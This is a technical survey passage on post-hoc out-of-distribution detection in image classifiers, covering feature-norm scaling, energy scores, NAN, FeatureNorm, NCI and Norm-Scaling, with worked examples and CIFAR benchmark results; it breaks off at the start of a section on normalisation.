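# Feature-Norm Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classifiers

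## Out-of-distribution detection, softmax confidence and the size of a feature vector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model learned in training. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, gives every image one of those ten labels, so it mislabels a picture of an apple, often with high confidence. An OOD detector is an extra rule that accepts images of the known classes (in-distribution, or ID) and rejects the rest.

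Feature-norm scaling is a family of rules for detecting out-of-distribution images with an already trained network. Each method measures the size or shape of the network's last internal vector for an image, converts the measurement into a scaling factor, and multiplies a later quantity by that factor before applying a threshold. The standard baseline is softmax confidence, the probability the classifier gives to its top class.

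### The task and its two error measures

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a widely used public benchmark, defines the task through labels. An image is OOD if its true label lies outside the classifier's fixed set of ID classes, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID if dog is one of those classes. Researchers call a change of class a semantic shift and a change of style or quality a covariate shift. Some researchers want detectors to flag both, including Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The CIFAR comparisons relevant to norm scaling test semantic shift.

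A detector gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. Here a higher score means "more likely ID", so the detector accepts images that score above the threshold. (Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, which makes no substantive difference.) Setting the threshold requires no OOD images. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) choose it so that a high fraction of ID images pass. A detector is post-hoc if it works on a trained network without changing the weights. All the norm-scaling methods are post-hoc, and much of their appeal is that anyone with a downloaded checkpoint can try them.

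Two metrics summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR@95, for which lower is better, is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass.

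The two can disagree badly. In a hypothetical test on 20 ID images and 20 OOD images, detector A ranks 18 of the ID images above every OOD image and the other two below every OOD image. Detector B ranks 14 of the OOD images below every ID image and the other six above every ID image.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95: OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images pass | Reversed version: ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images |
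|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 100% |

A has the higher AUROC because 18 of its 20 ID images score above every OOD image. But to accept 19 ID images, its threshold has to drop to the higher of the two remaining scores, and every OOD image scores above that. FPR@95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, so a method that raises their scores can cut FPR@95 a great deal while barely changing AUROC.

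The last column is there because the literature uses the name FPR@95 for both quantities. AUROC is the same whichever group a paper calls "positive", as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. FPR@95 depends on that choice, and in the toy case swapping the groups reverses the ranking. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers using each version that cite one another without stating which one they computed. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, follow the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol but define FPR@95 as the share of OOD images accepted, as this report does. FPR@95 figures from different tables are comparable only if the tables use the same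 definition.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD images are, which makes benchmarks easier to compare but can be a little misleading about how a detector performs in practice. Suppose 100 images in 10,000 are OOD and a detector has an FPR@95 of 30%. It catches 70 of the OOD images but also rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so about seven in eight rejections are false alarms.

### From image to logits

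Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional. Their last convolutional stage produces one small grid of numbers per channel, and the network averages each grid to a single number. These averages form the penultimate feature vector, h, which has 2,048 entries in a ResNet-50, a common image network. In the ResNet family, h comes after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so every entry of h is zero or more. Several scaling methods implicitly rely on this property.

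The feature norm is the size of the feature vector h. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 0) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm grows as the activity spreads over more entries, so a method that uses the L1 norm can reflect the shape of a feature vector as well as its length.

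A final linear layer turns h into one raw score per class, called a logit. In the notation of Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, with h for their feature vector, the logits are z = Wh + b. W holds one row of weights w for each class and b holds one constant, the bias, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so each logit can also take the form

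z = |w| |h| cos(angle) + b,

where |w| and |h| are L2 norms and the angle lies between the feature vector and that class's weight vector.

The feature norm |h| is the same for every class. Ignoring biases, doubling it without changing the direction of h doubles every logit and every gap between logits. The angles, weight lengths and biases determine which class has the largest logit, and |h| sets the scale of the logits. ID images tend to have larger feature norms than OOD images, so |h| can help a detector separate them. But the norm is only one factor in the product, so a long feature vector that is poorly aligned with every class weight still gives small logits.

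### Softmax confidence, max logit and energy

The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as the baseline detection score in 2016. They reported that a handwritten-digit classifier given random Gaussian noise produced a predicted-class probability of 91%. A softmax probability alone is therefore a poor guide to how confident one should be, but they argued that it can still be used for detection because OOD images tend to get lower values than correctly classified ID images.

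Two other scores use the logits more directly. The max logit is simply the largest entry of z. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits:

energy = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)),

for K classes. The name comes from statistical physics, where the free energy is the negative of this quantity. Liu and colleagues therefore speak of low energy for ID images, and they flip the sign to get a score that rises with ID-ness. The formula behaves like a smoothed maximum. It is never below the max logit and never above it by more than log K, which is about 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred.

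Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not change when every logit shifts by the same amount. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits (12, 8, 8) and another the logits (4, 0, 0). Each logit of the second image is 8 lower, but the top class still leads each of the others by 4, so both images get a softmax confidence of 0.965. Their energy scores differ, at about 12.04 and 4.04.

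The features can produce such a shift directly. Suppose the three classes have the weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with no bias. The feature vector (4, 0, 0, 0) then produces logits (4, 0, 0), and (4, 0, 0, 8) produces (12, 8, 8). Changing the fourth feature from 0 to 8 increases the feature vector's L2 norm from 4 to about 8.9, but softmax confidence stays the same because all three logits rise by 8.

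Softmax confidence partly reflects the feature norm. If the whole feature vector doubles in length and the logits go from (4, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 0), the gap doubles, but confidence rises only from 0.965 to 0.9993 because the softmax compresses the change. Any part of the norm's effect that raises all the logits equally leaves confidence unchanged.

Liu and colleagues connect the two scores with a short identity. Written for the energy score as defined here, it is

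log(softmax confidence) = max logit − energy.

They argue that ID images tend to have both a higher max logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the useful signal. As an example, they ran two images through a CIFAR-10 network, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Softmax confidence was 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

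The example doesn't show that energy achieves a higher AUROC than softmax confidence. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks images, not on the margins between them, and softmax confidence also ranks this pair correctly. To achieve a higher AUROC, energy has to correctly order pairs that softmax confidence gets wrong. Liu and colleagues also argue from theory that energy aligns with the probability density of the inputs, because training pushes the energy of ID data in the right direction. But the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 8 to every logit of an image leaves its loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't directly fix the shared level of the logits, which affects energy but not softmax confidence. Whether that level separates ID from OOD data in a given network has to be measured.

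*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposes the max logit to address a different fault in softmax confidence. When a classifier has many similar classes, an ordinary ID image may fit two of them equally well. Logits of (12, 12, 0) give a softmax confidence of 0.5, so a softmax detector may reject the image even though nothing about it is unfamiliar and its max logit is still 12. This matters much less with ten fairly distinct classes, so the max logit can improve detection more for a classifier with hundreds of fine-grained classes than for one trained on CIFAR-10.

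### One constant for all images, or a factor for each

Temperature scaling is an old way of rescaling logits. It divides every logit by a positive constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. Raising T flattens the probabilities, and lowering it sharpens them. Because T is the same for every image, it can't change how images rank by max logit. For example, with T = 2, max logits of 11 and 10 become 5.5 and 5. Temperature scaling therefore leaves the AUROC and FPR@95 of the max logit unchanged.

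Changing the temperature T can change how images rank by softmax confidence, but only because the softmax also depends on the other classes' logits. For example, two images with logits (4, 0, 0) and (3.5, 0, −10) have confidences of 0.965 and 0.971 at T = 1, so the second ranks higher. At T = 0.5 the confidences are 0.9993 and 0.9991, so the first ranks higher. As the temperature falls, the ranking depends more on the gap between the top two logits and less on the remaining classes.

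Norm scaling uses a factor that differs by image. Suppose an OOD image has a max logit of 11 and an ID image has one of 10, so the plain max logit ranks them wrongly. If the OOD image gets a scaling factor of 1.2 and the ID image 1.5, the scores become 13.2 and 15, which ranks them correctly. If the two factors are swapped, the scores become 16.5 and 12, and the method makes the error larger. The method therefore depends on the factor tending to be larger for ID images. A lesser condition is that the top logit must be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a larger number lowers it.

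A method can apply its scaling factor to the features, the logits or the finished score. Xu and colleagues' SCALE multiplies the features, and other methods multiply the logits. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) computes a factor from the channel grids before averaging and multiplies the finished score by it. If there is no bias and the score is the max logit, all three approaches give the same result. If the score is the energy, the results differ slightly. For example, with logits (4, 0, 0) and a factor of 2, scaling the logits gives an energy of 8.00, and scaling the score gives 8.07.

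Because of the bias, scaling the features can change the predicted class, while scaling the logits directly cannot. Xu and colleagues say that feature scaling preserves the order of the classes, so it does not reduce classification accuracy. Kim and colleagues add the condition that the bias must be zero. Suppose the features contribute 1 and 2 to the logits of two classes, whose biases are 1.5 and 0. The logits are 2.5 and 2, so the classifier predicts the first class. Doubling the features changes the logits to 3.5 and 4, so it predicts the second. A system can avoid this by taking its label from the original logits and using the scaled ones only for detection.

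After scaling, most methods score with energy instead of softmax confidence. In the running example, multiplying both sets of logits by 5 gives (60, 40, 40) and (20, 0, 0). Each softmax confidence is now about four parts in a billion below 1, a difference too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so both round to exactly 1. The energy scores are 60 and 20. Even with unlimited precision, the softmax of strongly scaled logits ranks images almost entirely by the scaled gap between the top two classes and still doesn't reflect the level shared by all the logits.

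Kim and colleagues prove that, for zero bias and a positive top logit, the max logit's share of the energy score never falls as the scaling factor rises, and that it approaches 1. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they found that the max logit made up on average 97.6% of the energy score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images. After SCALE-style scaling, the figures were 100.0% and 99.9%. By the identity above, the rest of the score is the negative logarithm of softmax confidence, so energy gives a small bonus to images the classifier is unsure about, which is the wrong direction for OOD detection. Scaling nearly eliminates this bonus, leaving a score close to the max logit times the image's own factor. Kim and colleagues add that the method does not require energy and that they use it because activation-shaping papers conventionally do.

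### Two CIFAR set-ups and the two uses of TinyImageNet

Papers on norm scaling report CIFAR results with either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution (ID) data. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and is harder than CIFAR-10, and averages from one arrangement do not apply to the other.

| | OpenOOD v1.5 | Six-dataset CIFAR suite |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD test data | The other CIFAR set, TinyImageNet | None |
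| Far-OOD test data | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | SVHN, Textures, Places365, LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize, iSUN |
| Networks | ResNet-18, three training runs | Varies: WideResNet, DenseNet-101, ResNet-18 |
| Usual summary | Near-OOD and far-OOD averages | One average over all six |

Near-OOD images resemble the training classes, while far-OOD images are clearly different from them. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sort the datasets by content. The near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, show particular objects, as CIFAR-10 does, whereas the far-OOD sets contain digits (MNIST and SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were also drawn from the same parent collection, so differences in image quality do little to distinguish them, and a detector has to rely on what the pictures show.

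For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They held back 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images for validation, along with 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 categories that do not appear in the OOD test data. Most scaling methods have a setting to choose, such as a percentile, and earlier papers sometimes tuned it on the test images themselves. In OpenOOD v1.5, the setting is the value that gives the best AUROC on the validation images. The CIFAR-10 test uses the remaining 9,000 ID images, and the threshold for FPR@95 is set so that the 450 with the lowest scores fall below it.

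The energy paper of Liu and colleagues uses the older six-dataset suite, as do Xu and colleagues and Hassan and colleagues. The suite has no near-OOD data, and four of its six sets (Places365, iSUN and the two versions of LSUN) consist of scenes. Zhang and colleagues left LSUN-Resize out of their benchmark because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. A strong average on this suite is therefore evidence about far-OOD detection, including some easy cases.

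Even within OpenOOD v1.5, reported averages are not always directly comparable. Kim and colleagues report a single mean over all six CIFAR-10 test sets, four of which are far-OOD, so far-OOD counts twice as much as near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues average near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, which shows more clearly how a method performs on each.

TinyImageNet is a dataset of 200 ImageNet classes that can appear in a results table in two roles. For a CIFAR classifier, it is near-OOD data, and the detector should reject its images. It can also be the training set, in which case its test images are ID and the OOD images come from other datasets. OpenOOD v1.5 uses TinyImageNet only as near-OOD data. The benchmark's 200-class training set, ImageNet-200, is a different selection of ImageNet classes, so results on one are not direct evidence about the other.

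## The feature norm used directly as a detection score

The simplest norm-based detector uses the feature norm |h| as the score, with no scaling factor, and rejects any image whose norm falls below a threshold. This works only if ID images tend to have larger feature norms than OOD images, and most scaling methods rely on some version of this gap. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) describe the gap as a general finding of recent work, and researchers have offered several explanations for it. However, the gap is often smaller on ordinary CIFAR classifiers than those explanations would suggest, and it disappears in some pretrained networks.

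### Why cross-entropy lengthens feature vectors

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class. If a training image has logits (4, 0, 0), there is no bias, and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.036. Doubling the feature vector doubles the logits and cuts the loss to 0.0007. If the second class is correct instead, the loss is 4.04. Doubling the feature vector then raises the loss to 8.00, and halving it lowers the loss to 2.24. So lengthening the feature vector lowers the loss on images that the network classifies correctly, and shortening it lowers the loss on images that the network gets badly wrong.

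Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a VGG-style network, a plain stack of convolutional layers, on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average feature norm of test images from known and unknown classes during training. The two averages started out similar, but the average for known classes rose much more, despite weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. They suggest that an image from an unknown class is like a hard training image, for which the network has learned to make a less confident prediction by keeping the feature vector short. They report that the norm alone did well as a detection score, although they proposed the max logit.

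This argument is weakest where it moves from hard training images to OOD images. No OOD image enters the loss, so nothing in training directly requires its features to be short. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a mechanism that could explain why they would be short anyway. In the networks they studied, the later weight matrices respond strongly to a limited set of directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along those directions. They fed rotated or noisy images to networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the distortion increased, a smaller share of each feature vector lay along those directions, so the later layers passed on less of the signal, and the shrinkage grew from layer to layer.

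But those distorted images still belonged to the training classes, so the experiment tested covariate shift, not new classes. A clean photograph of an unfamiliar animal may well activate the same directions as the animals in CIFAR-10, so the mechanism is more convincing for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones.

### How well the plain norm does on CIFAR-10

*Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) tested the feature norm as a detection score in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Some networks had ordinary cross-entropy training. The others divided each feature vector by its L2 norm before the final layer during training, so only the vector's direction affected the loss. In both cases, the score was the norm before any division.

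| OOD data | AUROC of the norm, ordinary training | AUROC of the norm, features normalised in training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 77.8% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 80.5% | 91.1% |

The ordinary networks did show a gap, but it was too small to make a competitive detector. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) lists softmax confidence at 91.5%, 87.2% and 88.9% on the same three datasets for a different CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

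Normalising the features makes their original norm more informative. The loss then ignores the length of h, so its gradient with respect to h is at right angles to h. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step at right angles to a vector makes it longer, so the norm grows with the amount of adjustment that training has made. Haas and colleagues found that the images with the longest final vectors were the ones whose features had changed most. They suggest that common visual features receive the most updates, which would make the norm a rough measure of familiarity.

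Regmi and colleagues independently proposed the same recipe with an added scaling constant. The recipe is a training method, so it doesn't help someone with an ordinary downloaded checkpoint. Even in the normalised networks, the norm had little advantage over softmax confidence. After Haas and colleagues shrank the features to stop the softmax from saturating, softmax confidence scored 96.8%, 88.7% and 90.7% on the three datasets. However, they tuned the amount of shrinking on test data, which somewhat favours softmax confidence.

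The plain feature norm of a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet did even worse, with AUROCs of 65.7% against SVHN and 63.5% against CIFAR-100. Normalised training raised the SVHN AUROC to 85.4% but lowered the CIFAR-100 AUROC to 62.0%. It also cut classification accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9%.

### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain the gap differently. They argue that a layer's L1 norm is approximately the max logit of a classifier hidden in that layer.

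Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. (For earlier layers, the weights depend on the image because they depend on which later ReLUs are active.) Replacing each weight with its sign, +1 or −1, gives a hidden classifier that adds the activations that count in favour of a class and subtracts those that count against it. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so no hidden logit can exceed the sum of all the activations, which is the L1 norm. A hidden logit equals the norm when every active feature counts in favour of the class.

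Suppose a layer has four features. The signs for class 1 are (+, −, +, −), and those for class 2 are the reverse. An ID image with activations (3, 0, 2, 0) has hidden logits of 5 and −5. Its L1 norm is also 5, so the norm equals the hidden max logit. An OOD image with activations (2, 2, 1, 0) has hidden logits of 1 and −1, but its L1 norm is still 5. The norm therefore cannot separate the two images, although the hidden classifier can.

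Park and colleagues prove that the norm and the hidden max logit converge when training aligns the activation pattern with the signs for the correct class. They also prove that OOD norms are smaller than ID norms if the hidden max logit is sufficiently lower for OOD images. That condition assumes much of what needs explaining, because the proof connects the norm gap to the familiar observation that classifiers are less confident on OOD images but doesn't establish why. The proof also suggests that the norm shares the weaknesses of other classifier-based scores, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

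Their measurements fit the theory fairly well. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden max logit had an average AUROC of 94.2% over five OOD datasets, compared with 92.4% for the L1 norm. They also found that networks developed varied activation patterns without meaningful class labels, even when trained with random binary labels or a separate label for every image. A network trained with the same label for every image did not, since that task doesn't require telling images apart.

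### The negative-aware norm

In the four-feature example, the norm fails because it does not reflect which features are off. A ReLU turns both −0.1 and −5 into zero, and a zero adds nothing to the norm. If the network recognises a class partly by switching certain features off, the plain norm misses that evidence.

Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm (NAN) recovers some of it. The calculation has three steps:

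1. Add up the activations of the last hidden layer after the ReLU, which gives the L1 norm.
2. Count the activations that are not zero.
3. Divide the sum by the count.

The result is the average size of the active features. In the example, the ID image scores 5/2 = 2.5 and the OOD image scores 5/3 = 1.67, so NAN ranks them correctly. However, NAN only counts the inactive features and cannot recover how far below zero they were before the ReLU.

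The feature norm's usefulness as a detection score depends heavily on which layer the features come from. Park and colleagues compared the usual averaged features with the hidden layer of a projection head, a small network that contrastive-learning methods add after the main one.

| Training set and network | Layer | AUROC of L1 norm | AUROC of NAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Averaged features | 93.3% | 93.6% |
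| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Projection head | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Averaged features | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Projection head | 58.0% | 92.3% |

An averaged feature is exactly zero only if its whole channel grid is zero, so the number of zeros in that layer is a weaker indication of which features are off. In ordinary classifiers, which have no projection head, NAN gained 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.8 on ImageNet. In the ImageNet network with a head, most of NAN's performance came from the count of active features. The reciprocal of that count alone had an average AUROC of 84.4% over seven OOD datasets, compared with 60.4% for the L1 norm and 87.4% for NAN.

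Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures for the L1 norm look much better than those Haas and colleagues report for ordinary training. The two groups used different OOD datasets and trained their networks differently. Haas and colleagues object that Park and colleagues' analysis relies on 800 epochs of training, an added head and a temperature setting. The CIFAR-10 set-up also normalises the vector that enters the final layer, much like the change that made the norm far more useful in Haas and colleagues' experiments. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the norm works on a standard checkpoint.

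Park and colleagues also used NAN to adjust another score, dividing a nearest-neighbour distance by it. On a CIFAR-10 network trained specifically for distance-based detection, this raised the average AUROC from 96.8% to 97.6%. Catalyst similarly adjusts a finished score by a factor computed for each image.

### Measuring the norm in an earlier block

Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the plain norm but questioned where to measure it. A convolutional network is a sequence of blocks, each outputting one grid of numbers per channel. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that OOD images strongly activated the last block, so their norms overlapped with those of ID images. The norm separated the two groups much better when measured one block earlier.

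They suspect that the structure of the block is part of the cause. A standard ResNet block adds its output to its input and applies batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data. They argue that this rescaling can inflate the response to unfamiliar images and that adding positive outputs increases the norm further. When they rearranged the layers inside the blocks of a ResNet-18, the average AUROC of their method rose from 94.4% to 95.9%. The improvement is consistent with their explanation, but rearranging the layers also changes what the network learns.

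Yu and colleagues' score, FeatureNorm, sets negative values in a block's output to zero, takes the Euclidean norm of each channel, and averages the norms over the channels. To choose a block without using OOD data, they cut training images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, which keeps much of the local texture but destroys the overall shape of the object. For every block, they divide the FeatureNorm of each original image by that of its shuffled version and average the ratios. They then use the block with the highest average.

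On CIFAR-10, this procedure selected the second-to-last block of ResNet-18 and of a WideResNet (a ResNet with more channels), and the third-to-last layer of VGG11. The selections were the same in all five training runs. For two of the three ImageNet networks in the same paper, the procedure selected the last block, so the last block is not always a bad place to measure.

The results below are averages over the six-dataset CIFAR suite, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR@95.

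| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy | FeatureNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.9% / 50.6% | 94.1% / 29.7% | 94.4% / 25.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 91.8% / 41.5% | 92.0% / 28.7% | 97.3% / 13.5% |
| VGG11 | 88.7% / 64.8% | 91.7% / 46.5% | 91.2% / 39.3% |

FeatureNorm beats softmax confidence on average with all three networks. Yu and colleagues report that it reduces FPR@95 by up to 52.77% on this benchmark. That figure is the relative improvement over energy on the WideResNet, where FPR@95 falls from 28.7% to 13.5%.

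The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. With ResNet-18, FeatureNorm cut the FPR@95 on SVHN from 52.1% to 7.1%, but its AUROC on Places365 was 84.6%, compared with 88.4% for softmax confidence. With VGG11, it had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on both Places365 and LSUN-Resize. Yu and colleagues attribute these differences to visual complexity. Simple images such as house numbers activate few filters in any block before the last, while busy images activate many of the edge detectors in the early blocks. A shallow network has few later blocks in which that activity can decrease.

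FeatureNorm partly measures how visually busy an image is. This helps it detect SVHN images but is of little use for detecting an unfamiliar object photographed in the same style as CIFAR-10. The suite contains no near-OOD data to test this, and Haas and colleagues say the method does not work well on such data.

Yu and colleagues also tried using the selected norm to correct existing scores. They replaced the factor |h| in each logit with the FeatureNorm of the selected block, which multiplies all of an image's logits by the same amount. With ResNet-18, the average AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 91.9% to 94.7%, and that of energy rose from 94.1% to 96.7%. The corrected energy score beat FeatureNorm alone with ResNet-18 and VGG11, but not with the WideResNet. In those two networks, at least, the direction of the features carried useful information that the norm alone does not capture.

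### Neural collapse

Liu and Qin derive the norm gap from neural collapse, a pattern that emerges when training continues after a classifier already labels all its training images correctly. Let μ_c be the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and μ_G the average over all classes. As training goes on, a network approaches four conditions:

- The features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean μ_c.
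- The centred class means, μ_c − μ_G, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. The angle between any two approaches 120° with three classes and about 96° with ten. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- The weight vector of each class points in the same direction as its centred mean.
- The classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

Checkpoints usually don't reach full collapse, but Liu and Qin point out that the trend toward it starts early in training. They argue that ID features have to lie some distance from the origin to spread out in this arrangement. The network is not trained on OOD images, so training does not push their features apart, and they tend to stay closer to the origin.

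This argument is incomplete because the frame fixes the angles between the centred means and makes their lengths equal, but does not determine what that length is. Shrinking every centred mean by a factor of ten still leaves a frame, so something else must set the length, such as the cross-entropy loss.

The frame is also centred on μ_G, not the origin. Suppose three classes have collapsed to the feature vectors (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6), so their global mean is (2, 2, 2). An OOD image whose feature vector equals this mean has an L2 norm of about 3.5, well below the 6 of every ID image, but its L1 norm is 6, the same as theirs. After a ReLU, the L1 norm is the sum of the features, so it can fail to detect an OOD image that activates every class a little.

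Haas and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same theory. If neural collapse makes all the class means equally long, training removes variation from the norm. They hypothesise that the network does this by producing similar norms for any input. Measurements on their ordinary ResNet-18 support this view, since average norms were almost the same for CIFAR-10, SVHN, random noise and CIFAR-10 images with scrambled pixels. The theory cannot settle the disagreement because it describes only training features, and those can have equal norms whether or not there is a large gap between their norms and those of out-of-distribution inputs.

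More collapse does not always improve detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that adding a loss term to force tighter class clusters made OOD detection worse.

### NCI: closeness to the class weights plus the norm

Liu and Qin's detector, NCI (Neural Collapse Inspired), uses the third condition as well as the norm. It subtracts μ_G from the feature vector and measures the angle between the result and the weight vector w of the predicted class. The score is

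NCI = |w| cos(angle) + α |h|₁,

where |h|₁ is the L1 norm and α controls how much it counts. An ID image should point towards its class's weight vector, so the first term should be large. The factor |w| makes the detector more lenient for classes with longer weight vectors, which tend to cover larger regions of feature space. Liu and Qin choose α from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, using images of random noise as validation data. The norm is an added term here, so it cannot amplify the first term as a scaling factor would.

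The NCI paper reports results separately for each of the six OpenOOD v1.5 datasets for CIFAR. The near-OOD and far-OOD averages below are calculated from those results.

| Network and ID data | Near-OOD AUROC, softmax confidence | Near-OOD AUROC, NCI | Far-OOD AUROC, softmax confidence | Far-OOD AUROC, NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 88.8% | 90.7% | 91.3% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 96.1% |
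| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 75.3% | 72.0% | 87.2% |

The gains depend on both the network and the OOD data. On ResNet-18 they are under one point, and NCI does slightly worse than softmax confidence on MNIST and SVHN. On the same network, a nearest-neighbour detector that does not use the norm averages 92.2% AUROC over all six datasets, compared with 90.5% for NCI. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, NCI improves far-OOD detection by about 15 points but does not improve near-OOD detection. Its AUROC against CIFAR-10 images is 69.8%, compared with 74.1% for softmax confidence.

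The norm term doesn't improve detection on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the average AUROC is 90.47% without it and 90.46% with it. Liu and Qin acknowledge that the L1 norm doesn't separate ID from OOD images well in this case. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the class clusters are looser, the term raises the average AUROC from 84.4% to 88.6%.

Changing the training helped far more than adding the norm term. When Liu and Qin applied NCI to a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with T2FNorm, NCI's near-OOD AUROC rose from 88.8% to 92.7% and its far-OOD AUROC from 91.3% to 97.6%.

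### Later changes to the norm

More recent detectors still use the norm gap, but they change what they measure or how much influence the norm has. *DAVIS* (2026) uses the channel grids that a network normally reduces to averages. For most channels, the mean, standard deviation and maximum are all higher for ID images than for OOD images, and the maximum separates the two better than the mean does. Averaging therefore weakens the signal available to detectors that use h.

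*BootOOD* (2025) generates artificial OOD features from ID data and trains an extra head to distinguish them from ID features by their norm. The main classifier then doesn't have to handle both classification and OOD detection, but the method is not post-hoc.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests how much of the norm to keep in a score based on curvature in feature space. With ImageNet-200 as the ID data, fully normalising the features made the curvature of ID and OOD images almost identical. Partial normalisation worked better than none, widening the average gap between ID and OOD scores from 0.90 to 1.01 and reducing the spread of the OOD scores.

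## Norm-Scaling: normalising the logits of each class separately

Norm-Scaling is a method that Ravikumar and Roy proposed in *Norm-Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). It standardises each class's logit with a mean and standard deviation for that class, applies the softmax, and uses the softmax confidence as the detection score. The name refers to normalising the logits, and the method never measures the length of a feature vector.

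### Why one similarity value can mean different things

Ravikumar and Roy start from the dot product of an image's feature vector with the average feature vector of a class, which they call angular similarity. Despite the name, it also grows with the length of the image's feature vector, so it doesn't measure angle alone. They use the logit as a stand-in for this dot product because a class's weight vector roughly matches its average feature vector. The logit also depends on the length of the class's weight vector and on its bias, so two classes can easily have logits in different ranges.

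They plotted the top logits of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for three predicted classes and for images of Gaussian noise. A threshold of 20 could separate one of the classes from the noise, but not the other two. At a logit of 20, the probability density was about 0.038 for the first class and 0.018 for one of the others, which they interpreted as lower certainty for the second. Lower density is weak evidence of lower certainty, because density also falls when a logit is unusually high. A sounder interpretation is that a logit of 20 may be typical for one class and low for another.

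*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes the same problem outside CIFAR-10, in microscope images of tissue. A single threshold that accepted 99% of all scores rejected almost no healthy tissue, but it rejected a significant fraction of the abnormalities that the classifier had been trained to recognise. To address this, the paper uses a separate threshold for each predicted class.

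### The normalisation

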